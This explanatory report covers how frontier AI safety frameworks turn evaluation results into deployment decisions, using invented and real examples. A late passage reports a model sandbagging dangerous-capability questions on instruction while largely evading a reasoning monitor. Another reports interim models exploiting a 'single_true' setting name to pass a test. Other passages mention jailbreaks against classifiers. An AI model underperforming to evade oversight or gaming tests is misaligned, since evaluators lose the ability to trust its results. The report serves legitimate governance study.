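# Thresholds and decision rules in frontier AI safety frameworks: how evaluation results become deployment consequences

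## From a test score to a release decision

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers, and what it will do if it finds one. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. About a dozen companies have published such policies. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Most companies test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or can do AI research well enough to speed up the field.

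A framework is built around a conditional promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than a hundred experts, calls this an "if-then commitment": if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company will put certain protections in place. The company checks for the ability with tests, which yield percentages and transcripts. The promised response is an expensive action, such as holding back a product or stopping a training run. People at the company have to take several steps to get from the test results to that action.

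### The steps in order

Heron is a new AI model that is strong in biology. The model, its company and the figures for it are invented for this example. Before training began, the company's staff wrote a threat model, an account of who might do harm with an AI model and by what route. Theirs describes a person with an undergraduate science degree and no team who wants to make and release a known pathogen, but today would probably fail for lack of expertise. From this they derived a capability threshold, which describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Heron crosses the threshold if it can significantly help such a person to succeed. Several real companies use similar wording, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve policies by the research group METR.

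The company can't measure "significantly help" directly, so it runs evaluations. It asks Heron 200 questions that a novice would need to ask when laboratory work goes wrong. Before the test, engineers have to undo whatever might hide the model's ability. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will score badly even if it could answer them, so they test a version that hardly ever refuses, give it software tools and spend weeks on the prompts. This effort to draw out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and it has no natural end. In the 2025 text that METR quotes, OpenAI regards any single round of it as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

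Heron scores 68 percent. The company had set its indicative threshold in advance at 60 percent, a score suggesting that a model may have reached the capability threshold. Heron's result only requires the company to investigate further. It recruits novices, gives half of them Heron and the other half a search engine, and asks both groups to plan the production of a harmless stand-in virus. The Heron group does better, but the sample is small and the size of the advantage is uncertain.

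A committee must then make a determination, the formal finding that Heron has or has not reached the capability threshold. It could clear the model because the trial does not prove that Heron has reached the threshold, or treat it as above the threshold because the trial does not show that it is safely below. The committee takes the second, more cautious course, which follows a rule-out standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes real cases from 2025, in which several developers announced that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

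The determination triggers the required safeguards. For Heron, these are filters that block dangerous exchanges, monitoring of accounts, and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief with a copy of the weights could run Heron without any filters. Specialists then spend weeks trying to break the protections. They find one way past the filters, the company closes it, and the committee concludes that the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is low enough. The chief executive approves release through the company's own servers and rules out a public download of the weights. Whether the company may train a stronger successor is a separate decision. It depends largely on security, since thieves can steal even an unreleased model.

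Heron was tested after its training had finished, which is the easy case. A model can also pass a threshold during training, so companies have to decide how often to test. Anthropic (2023) set an interval in the first version of its policy. It measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power that a model of the same ability would have needed without improvements in training technique. It planned to test after every fourfold increase, and aimed to set the tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Suppose that level is 600 units, so the tests trigger at 100. A model that narrowly misses the trigger at 99 units is next tested at 396, still well below 600, so training can continue during the tests. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a thinner margin, with a sixfold interval and a buffer of at least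 sixfold. Both calculations are only as reliable as the company's estimate of the dangerous level, and no company had yet built a model that reached it.

### Four kinds of limit

The word "threshold" causes confusion because people use it for limits on different things. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes between limits on training compute, on capability and on risk. A limit on a test score should be distinguished from all three.

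Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained on more than 10^25 operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider faces stricter duties. A company can work out this figure before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that better algorithms may let a small model become dangerous, while some large models have only benign abilities. Compute is therefore useful for deciding which models to test, but it cannot settle what to do with them after testing.

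Safety frameworks set limits on test scores, but the scores can measure different things. Anthropic's first policy tested for a worrying ability. A model that succeeded at 50 percent of a set of tasks on autonomous action counted as showing early signs of an ability to replicate itself. Magic, a coding start-up, used general skill as a stand-in for such an ability. It had to build a full set of danger tests once a model reached 50 percent accuracy on a public programming test. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tested how well a model refuses. Before deployment, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, so a model that knew all the answers could still pass by refusing to give them.

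Capability thresholds are usually described in words. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for "High" biological capability is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats, which means help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. This definition doesn't include a test score, so someone has to argue from a model's scores whether it has reached the threshold.

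A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Other industries have numerical risk thresholds, but AI companies typically do not. Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

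The difference between capability and risk is easiest to see in arithmetic. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. Say there are 1,000 attempts a year, 1 percent succeed and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If a public model doubles the success rate, it adds another $100 million. If the company offers the same model only to vetted customers, and this cuts exposure to a tenth, the addition falls to $10 million. The model's capability has not changed at all. For the same reason, Anterola and colleagues note, one model can meet OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks, which describes what a model can do, without meeting Google DeepMind's level,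 which describes added harm.

By this reasoning, risk is the right thing to limit, and Koessler and colleagues agree in principle. But they think nobody can estimate N, P and h for AI with much confidence, so they recommend that companies state a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then decide mainly by capability. Most companies decide mainly by capability but have not stated a risk threshold, so a reader usually cannot tell how much risk a given capability threshold is meant to allow.

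### Where judgement enters

Even a firmly worded framework leaves people to judge whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic's 2023 policy was among the strictest of these documents, but it still left the company room to decide whether a threshold had been reached. If a model triggered an evaluation before the next level of protection was ready, the company was to pause training and analyse the result. If staff concluded that the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the dangerous level, they could write new tests, amend the policy through a formal process and resume training. This provision is sensible because tests do give false alarms, but it also gives a company a way to explain away a result. In early 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question,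 although companies had been making that decision for more than a year.

OpenAI first judged safeguards by something close to a measurement. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff ran the same evaluations before and after adding protections, and only a model rated "medium" or below with protections in place could be released. In the framework's worked example, the testing team rates a new model "high" for persuasion, an internal Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence and agrees a plan of protections, and the company's leadership approves the plan. The team tests again, finds "medium", and the release goes ahead unless the board of directors overrules it. By 2025 OpenAI's wording was looser, and safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The advisory group made a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate took the final decision and accepted any residual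 risk. The standard in Google DeepMind's 2025 text is a level of risk that is appropriate and "proportionate", with examples of what might count.

None of these phrases specifies how strong the safeguards must be. A company can therefore become more permissive without changing its capability thresholds, by accepting weaker safeguards as sufficient. Comparing thresholds alone will not reveal this.

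### Origins and spread

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from METR, then called ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center, and in particular from the researcher Paul Christiano. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argues that people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry could both accept a policy under which development stops if tests find a dangerous ability and continues if they do not. This required the evaluations to be accurate enough, and METR acknowledged that nobody had yet shown they could be. It also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. To address the worry that careful companies would slow down while careless ones pressed on, METR proposed an escape clause that would let a company continue in some such cases, provided it told its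 staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind from a major AI company on 19 September 2023. It modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Claude 2, its model at the time, was classed as level 2. The policy listed the abilities that defined level 3 and the protections required at that level, and Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training any level 3 model. It also promised to pause if its precautions fell behind its models' abilities, and to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause.

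OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with ratings from "low" to "critical" for cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. If a model still rated above "high" after protections, OpenAI could develop it further only to make it safer. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's version on 17 May 2024. The company's staff identified routes to serious harm, then determined the minimum capabilities a model would need for each, which they called Critical Capability Levels. If protections were not ready in time, the company would pause deployment or development, or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Allowing this alternative made the commitment much weaker than Anthropic's.

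That same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promised to publish their own frameworks. Few had one yet. The first edition of METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), could compare only three detailed policies. By late 2025 there were at least twelve, over half of them announced that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). When METR compiled its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had still not published a framework, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published a framework nor promised one.

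### What the policies have in common

METR's December 2025 edition covers twelve policies and checks each for nine elements.

| Element | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
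| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Process for updates | 12 | none |

Every company promises safeguards and some form of oversight. Fewer make commitments that could require them to stop work, and the fewest commit to elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's full ability. This matters because Magic and xAI have capability thresholds but no stated intention to do this, so a low score from either could mean that the model is weak or that the company didn't test it hard enough.

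METR counts eight policies that contain conditions for halting development, but fewer than eight companies have committed themselves to stop, and the exact number depends on how one reads the wording. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, must pause work on a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security. Microsoft will pause if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but does not define when a pause is necessary. For Google DeepMind, METR quotes only a list of circumstances in which the company would consider the risk of continuing acceptable.

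The count also stops at December 2025. It is based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy, up to 3.4, five of them from 2026.

### Where opinions divide

Hardly anyone in this field objects to the chain from test score to release decision, but people disagree about how much of it a company should settle before the results come in. Some want capability thresholds and their safeguards fixed in advance, so that a company cannot revise its commitments when a launch is near. Others think the tests are too crude for that and want a committee to weigh the scores along with everything else. A third group argues that words like "significantly" will always be open to interpretation and wants numerical limits, either on test results or on risk itself. Recent versions of Anthropic's framework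 have moved towards published risk reports, in which the company argues its case. Some people want public authorities to take over part of the job by setting the rules or checking them.

Which of these is best depends a great deal on whether tests can show that a model has crossed a threshold. If they can't, fixed thresholds lose much of their purpose, and so do most numbers. It also depends on whether companies follow their rules when doing so would mean giving up a launch or a lead over a rival. The remaining question is how much people outside the company can learn from a label such as "High" when they usually see little of the reasoning behind it.

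## The case for fixed lines with safeguards set in advance

Anthropic built the first frontier safety framework on the idea that a company should decide and publish, before any model has a given capability, which safeguards that capability will require.

The main argument for setting lines and safeguards in advance is that people can agree to a strict rule more easily before they know which launch it will delay. By the time a model is ready for release, the company has paid for its training, customers are waiting and a rival may have just released something similar. The people who judge whether the model is dangerous work for a company that will lose money if they decide it is. Supporters compare committing early to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came near the Sirens. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy,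 a commenter who thought the company had broken an earlier promise recalls hearing its employees make this comparison more than a dozen times. According to the commenter, the employees called the policy an explicit commitment and said that outsiders should hold the company to it.

A fixed line is also easier to check. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, under a policy that allowed three months between rounds. The delay was trivial, but anyone who knew the dates could see that the company had missed a deadline, which would have been impossible if the policy had only promised to test "regularly".

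Setting safeguards in advance also lets a company start building them before it has a dangerous model, which matters because security good enough to keep out professional thieves takes a long time to build. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it expected the requirements for its next level to apply within a year or two, and expected meeting them to take substantial investment and planning.

The drawback is that a company has to write these rules when it knows least about the models they will cover. Anthropic admitted this in 2023, comparing the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it".

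### The 2023 policy

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Level 1 was for systems that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for models with early signs of dangerous ability, such as one that could provide information about biological weapons that a search engine would not turn up, but too unreliably to be useful. A model reached level 3 if it either substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or scored at least 50 percent on the autonomous action tasks.

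A model also counted as level 3 if further training and tools could bring it to that point for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. The rule included further training because a thief could cheaply train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Anthropic attached two sets of safeguards to each level. Containment measures had to be in place before it trained a model or stored its weights, and deployment measures before anyone, including its own staff, used the model. At level 3, containment required security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists and would make theft expensive even for a state. Before deployment, leading experts had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model with its safeguards in place. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least dozens of hours for each subject.

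Anthropic also planned for mistakes. If a model passed the next level unnoticed during training, staff were to lock down its weights at once, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. If a released model proved more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks among existing customers.

Anthropic measured added risk against a world without other advanced AI systems, so a dangerous model did not become acceptable because a competitor already sold one like it. The company reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

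### Version 2, step by step

Anthropic replaced this policy in October 2024 and made smaller changes in March and May 2025. In version 2, an ASL is a set of safeguards, and a model no longer has a level of its own. Separate capability thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, lists four of these thresholds. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

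| Threshold | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | ASL-3 for deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 for both (expected, but not yet defined) |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 for security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
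| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 for security, and probably a similar written case |

The last threshold, AI R&D-5, is defined by growth in effective compute. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training contributed a factor of roughly 3. Together these multiply to about 35-fold growth a year. A model reaches the threshold if it would compress two years of such growth into one, a roughly thousandfold increase (35 × 35). But this figure describes an effect on the world, and no test of a single model can measure it directly.

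Cyberattacks had no threshold at all. Anthropic promised to keep studying them and to decide later whether they needed one.

The procedure began by quickly comparing a model with the last one to be fully assessed. The model needed a new full assessment if effective compute had risen at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order one at any time. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

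In a full assessment, staff had to show that they had identified the most likely and most serious ways the model could cause catastrophe, and that it lacked the skills to carry them out. They had to test it without its trained refusals and with the tools and expert prompting a realistic attacker would have. They also had to estimate, informally, how much it might improve before the next round. The aim was to finish within about a month.

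The staff then wrote a capability report arguing that the model was far enough below each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument succeeded. If it failed, Anthropic followed the rule-out standard and treated the model as above the threshold.

In that case the company had to meet the ASL-3 standards and document this in a second report, on safeguards. The deployment standard required protections "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The security standard required protection against theft by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not by a state targeting Anthropic specifically. The company expected meeting the security standard to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees. The same two people judged whether the safeguards were sufficient, and had to approve them again at least once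 a year.

Anthropic could deploy a model if it met either of two conditions:

1. The model was far enough below the existing thresholds for the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards to be adequate.
2. The model had passed a threshold, but the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had shown that it was far enough below the next set of thresholds.

Before going ahead, the two officers had to send their decision and the evidence to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The policy did not require either body to approve the release.

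If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company could use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as blocking all answers on a subject. If that was impossible, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training of any model of comparable ability until it met the security standard, though not necessarily the deployment standard.

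A footnote weakened this arrangement by allowing Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, though it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. In 2023 it had refused to treat rivals' models as an excuse for its own. A promise with this exception still restrains a company's own impatience, but it protects much less against competitive pressure, which is much of the pressure companies face.

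### Why Anthropic gave up most of its numbers

Version 1 named the autonomy tasks and the score that counted as a warning. In version 2, staff chose the tests as they went and used the results to argue their case. The old autonomy threshold became a checkpoint, based on software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it required Anthropic to test further and speed up its preparations, but no longer triggered ASL-3 automatically.

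SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, saw this change to Anthropic's policy as a step backwards. It had expected the policy to become more precise as the technology matured, but found that descriptions had replaced measurable limits. SaferAI argued that Anthropic was now asking to be trusted and could shift its limits as its models improved. An outsider can check, at least in principle, whether a model completes 50 percent of a list of tasks, but two honest people may disagree about whether it could replace a junior researcher.

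Anthropic said it made the change partly because tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or give false alarms for models that are far from dangerous. The company had also come to believe that the autonomy skills in its first policy did not require ASL-3 at the levels it had originally set. Its best tests changed so often that having the board approve each one beforehand was impractical. It dropped the promise of a sixfold safety margin because nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to say how large the margin should be.

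Experience under the first policy supports much of this. Anthropic admitted that in one domain it had never designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering. The company called the risk of serious underestimation low. In a reply to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), an online critique of the new version, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that elicitation had fallen significantly short. The employee added that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have taken them across. A fixed score offers little protection if testers can fall that far short of eliciting a model's real ability.

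SaferAI's comparison also makes the first policy look more exact than it was. Its 50 percent rule covered only autonomy. Anthropic had always described the misuse threshold in words, not numbers, and it later called the autonomy tasks placeholders.

The harder criticism is about who applies the new descriptions. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman accepted that a company can hardly specify exact protections years ahead. But he argued that a policy that states only goals does little to constrain the company, so everything depends on the procedure for applying it, which was little more than a decision by two people inside the company. He wanted strong outside auditing. Version 2.2 provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not of whether its decisions were right. A contributor to another online discussion, *Anthropic's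 updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, pointed out that one of the two decision-makers is the chief executive, who has a strong incentive to deploy because holding back might endanger the company.

The safeguards were open to the same objection. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, compared company frameworks in 2025 and found that Anthropic described its ASL-3 deployment measures as high-level outcomes, without measurable protocols. For instance, Anthropic required expert attackers to fail but deliberately set no number of hours or pass mark. Version 2 therefore fixed the order of events but left the content of each step to judgement.

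Magic, the coding start-up, came closest to a mechanical rule. METR names it and xAI as relying heavily on numerical benchmarks, which most companies do not. An outsider with access to a Magic model could run the public programming test and see whether it had reached the 50 percent mark. But reaching that score only obliged Magic to build its tests for dangerous capabilities. Magic described the dangers themselves through examples, such as a model that enables a non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent, so someone would still have to use judgement before any expensive safeguard followed.

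### Claude Opus 4 and the third level

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Its *System Card* (2025) for the two models explains the decision in unusual detail.

One team tested many versions of each model from different stages of training, including some without trained refusals, and reported the highest score any version achieved. A second team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the determination. Most of the tests were designed to rule a threshold out, so a low score would show that the model was safely below it. A few could rule it in, which required a higher score on a harder test.

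The most elaborate test was a trial with 8 to 10 people per group. Each participant had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent, the Opus 4 group 63 percent and the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent. Anthropic calculated each model's uplift by dividing its group's average score by the control group's. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant additional risk.

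Two other tests had the models work through the long process of acquiring a dangerous virus. The rest covered narrower skills.

| Test | Limit | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules ASL-3 out, over 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
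| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Equal to or better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A usable design that evades several screening methods | Not met | Not met |
| General laboratory skills | Human level on all four tasks | Three of four | Not met |

Someone applying these limits mechanically would get contradictory answers. Opus 4 stayed within the acceptable range in the planning trial, passed the upper limit on one virology task and scored between the limits on the other. It beat the experts on the questions with images, but so had Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released earlier under ASL-2. On the weapons knowledge questions, it scored slightly below Sonnet 3.7's 18, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

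The planning trial was also too small to settle much. Anthropic reports a margin of ±13 percentage points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. At the extremes of those ranges, the uplift could be as low as 1.3x or as high as 6.3x, a range that includes both limits. Every participant made at least one critical error, so none of the plans would have worked as written.

Evidence that was not measured against a numerical limit supported caution. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, although it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried.

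Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but did not say that the model had crossed the threshold. The model's uplift of 2.53 was below the acceptable limit but, in the company's view, too close to it. Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, partly because the model did no better than its predecessor on harder biology tests. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. Its scores on both virology tasks fell between the limits, a range that Anthropic said called for further evaluation, but the planning trial and the specialists suggested only a modest improvement over the older model.

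Both decisions are reasonable, and the published limits let a reader follow the argument, but nobody could have predicted the decisions from the policy and the scores alone. If the planning trial had been the only fixed test, Opus 4 would have passed and been released with weaker safeguards. Judgement led to a stricter outcome than the trial result alone would have, which supports Anthropic's case for dropping prespecified tests. Critics worry that judgement will lead to a more lenient outcome in some future case.

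Early preparation also made the decision easier. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 to build the stronger protections for its next top model, whether or not that model needed them. It wanted to have them ready in time and to practice running them. This is good evidence that a line drawn in advance makes a company prepare, but weaker evidence that the line would stop a launch, because by May 2025 Anthropic could follow its rule and still release the model.

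Anthropic screened Opus 4 conversations with classifiers, separate AI models that read prompts and answers and can block an answer as it is being written. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections across many questions, because someone making a weapon would need help over a long period. Slower monitoring looked for whatever the classifiers had missed, and outside researchers could earn a bounty for finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic aimed to patch new ones within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

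Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. It began to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, because a large model's weights take up so much space that a thief sending them out slowly would have a good chance of being noticed. Employees who needed access to the weights now had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expired automatically. Staff in security and related roles made up 5.2 percent of the company, just inside the range the policy had predicted. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard by excluding more kinds of insider from the threats it had to protect against.

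Anthropic described the step as provisional and said that it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing cleared it. Ruling out thresholds remained difficult with later models. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but added that confidently ruling this out now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with version 3.

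## The case for test scores as indicators and a committee that decides

Anthropic came to rely on judgement gradually, after finding its first fixed limits unsatisfactory. OpenAI and Google DeepMind regard judgement as the right way to decide. In both companies' frameworks, a test score is a sign that a model may have become dangerous, and people weigh it against whatever else they know before acting.

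Companies have good reasons to treat test scores as indicators and let a committee decide. No company can test directly whether its model would help a terrorist release a pathogen. It tests a related ability, such as whether the model can spot the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure, and someone has to judge how much can be inferred from the result about the real danger. OpenAI describes its automated tests as measuring proxies. Its determinations draw on the scores but also on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how good the tests were.

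Tests sometimes go wrong in ways that the score doesn't show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026 with the release of the company's most capable model, describes a test in which the model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one would in each task, but OpenAI didn't tell the model this. Staff who read the transcripts found that some interim versions of the model had inferred it from the name of a software setting, which contained "single_true". Under a rule tied to the score, any gain from this clue would have counted as knowledge of biology.

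A model could also fail a test on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions it had deliberately missed. Following such instructions is different from underperforming unprompted, but a company that clears models because they score low has to consider that possibility too. OpenAI's framework calls for test methods that overcome such underperformance or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

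Google DeepMind gives a more general reason. It expects that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "balancing safety with innovation". The people who decide may therefore consider a safeguard's drawbacks as well as the harm it prevents, while a limit on a test score cannot account for both.

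### Which dangers OpenAI tracks

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, applies judgement before any testing begins, in the choice of what to test for. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** Staff can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** They can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
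3. **Severe.** The harm could meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that level of skill, using the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to prevent it once the process had begun.

OpenAI concluded that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. Persuasion, which the 2023 framework used as its worked example, did not. OpenAI now handles it through its usage policies and other measures. Nuclear and radiological weapons became a "research category", partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. The other research categories are a model's ability to act alone over long periods, to replicate itself, to deliberately underperform in tests and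 to undermine its own safeguards. OpenAI promises to study these dangers but sets no High or Critical threshold for them.

OpenAI argues that tests are too crude to decide a case by themselves, but it also requires a danger to be measurable before setting a threshold for it. This means a danger without a good test gets no threshold, however severe it is. The framework partly addresses this problem. For example, if OpenAI discovers that a model rated High or Critical tends to undermine its safeguards, the argument that those safeguards are adequate has to take this into account.

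### High and Critical

Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it creates a new kind of route to severe harm, one with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new threat without human intervention |
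| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months on end |

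OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation. At the Critical rate, which is five times the 2024 rate, a step of that size would take about four weeks, so OpenAI's baseline for 2024 is roughly 20 weeks.

OpenAI requires security controls for models rated High in any of the three categories. Models rated High in biology or cybersecurity also need safeguards against misuse before external use. The table of requirements adds safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use only for cybersecurity. OpenAI reasons that a model skilled at hacking might break through the systems that contain and monitor it, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk. A model rated High only in self-improvement needs just the security controls, although OpenAI considers that level a warning that much larger investments must be well under way.

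If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

### The Safety Advisory Group

The procedure covers any new or changed release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. This includes every new frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only employees will use it. It can also include an existing model offered in a new way. If OpenAI lets customers retrain a model or publishes its weights, earlier safety findings may no longer hold.

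Staff begin with automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations because it can repeat them for each of its increasingly frequent releases. They set an indicative threshold for each test beforehand. Staff can also use a slower "deep dive", which might involve specialists probing the model, an outside evaluation or a laboratory study. Deep dives are partly a check on whether the automated tests are accurate. Under the framework, tests should have high precision and high recall, so that they rarely raise a false alarm and rarely miss a dangerous model. Calculating either rate requires an independent way to establish which models are dangerous, and deep dives are the closest thing OpenAI has to one.

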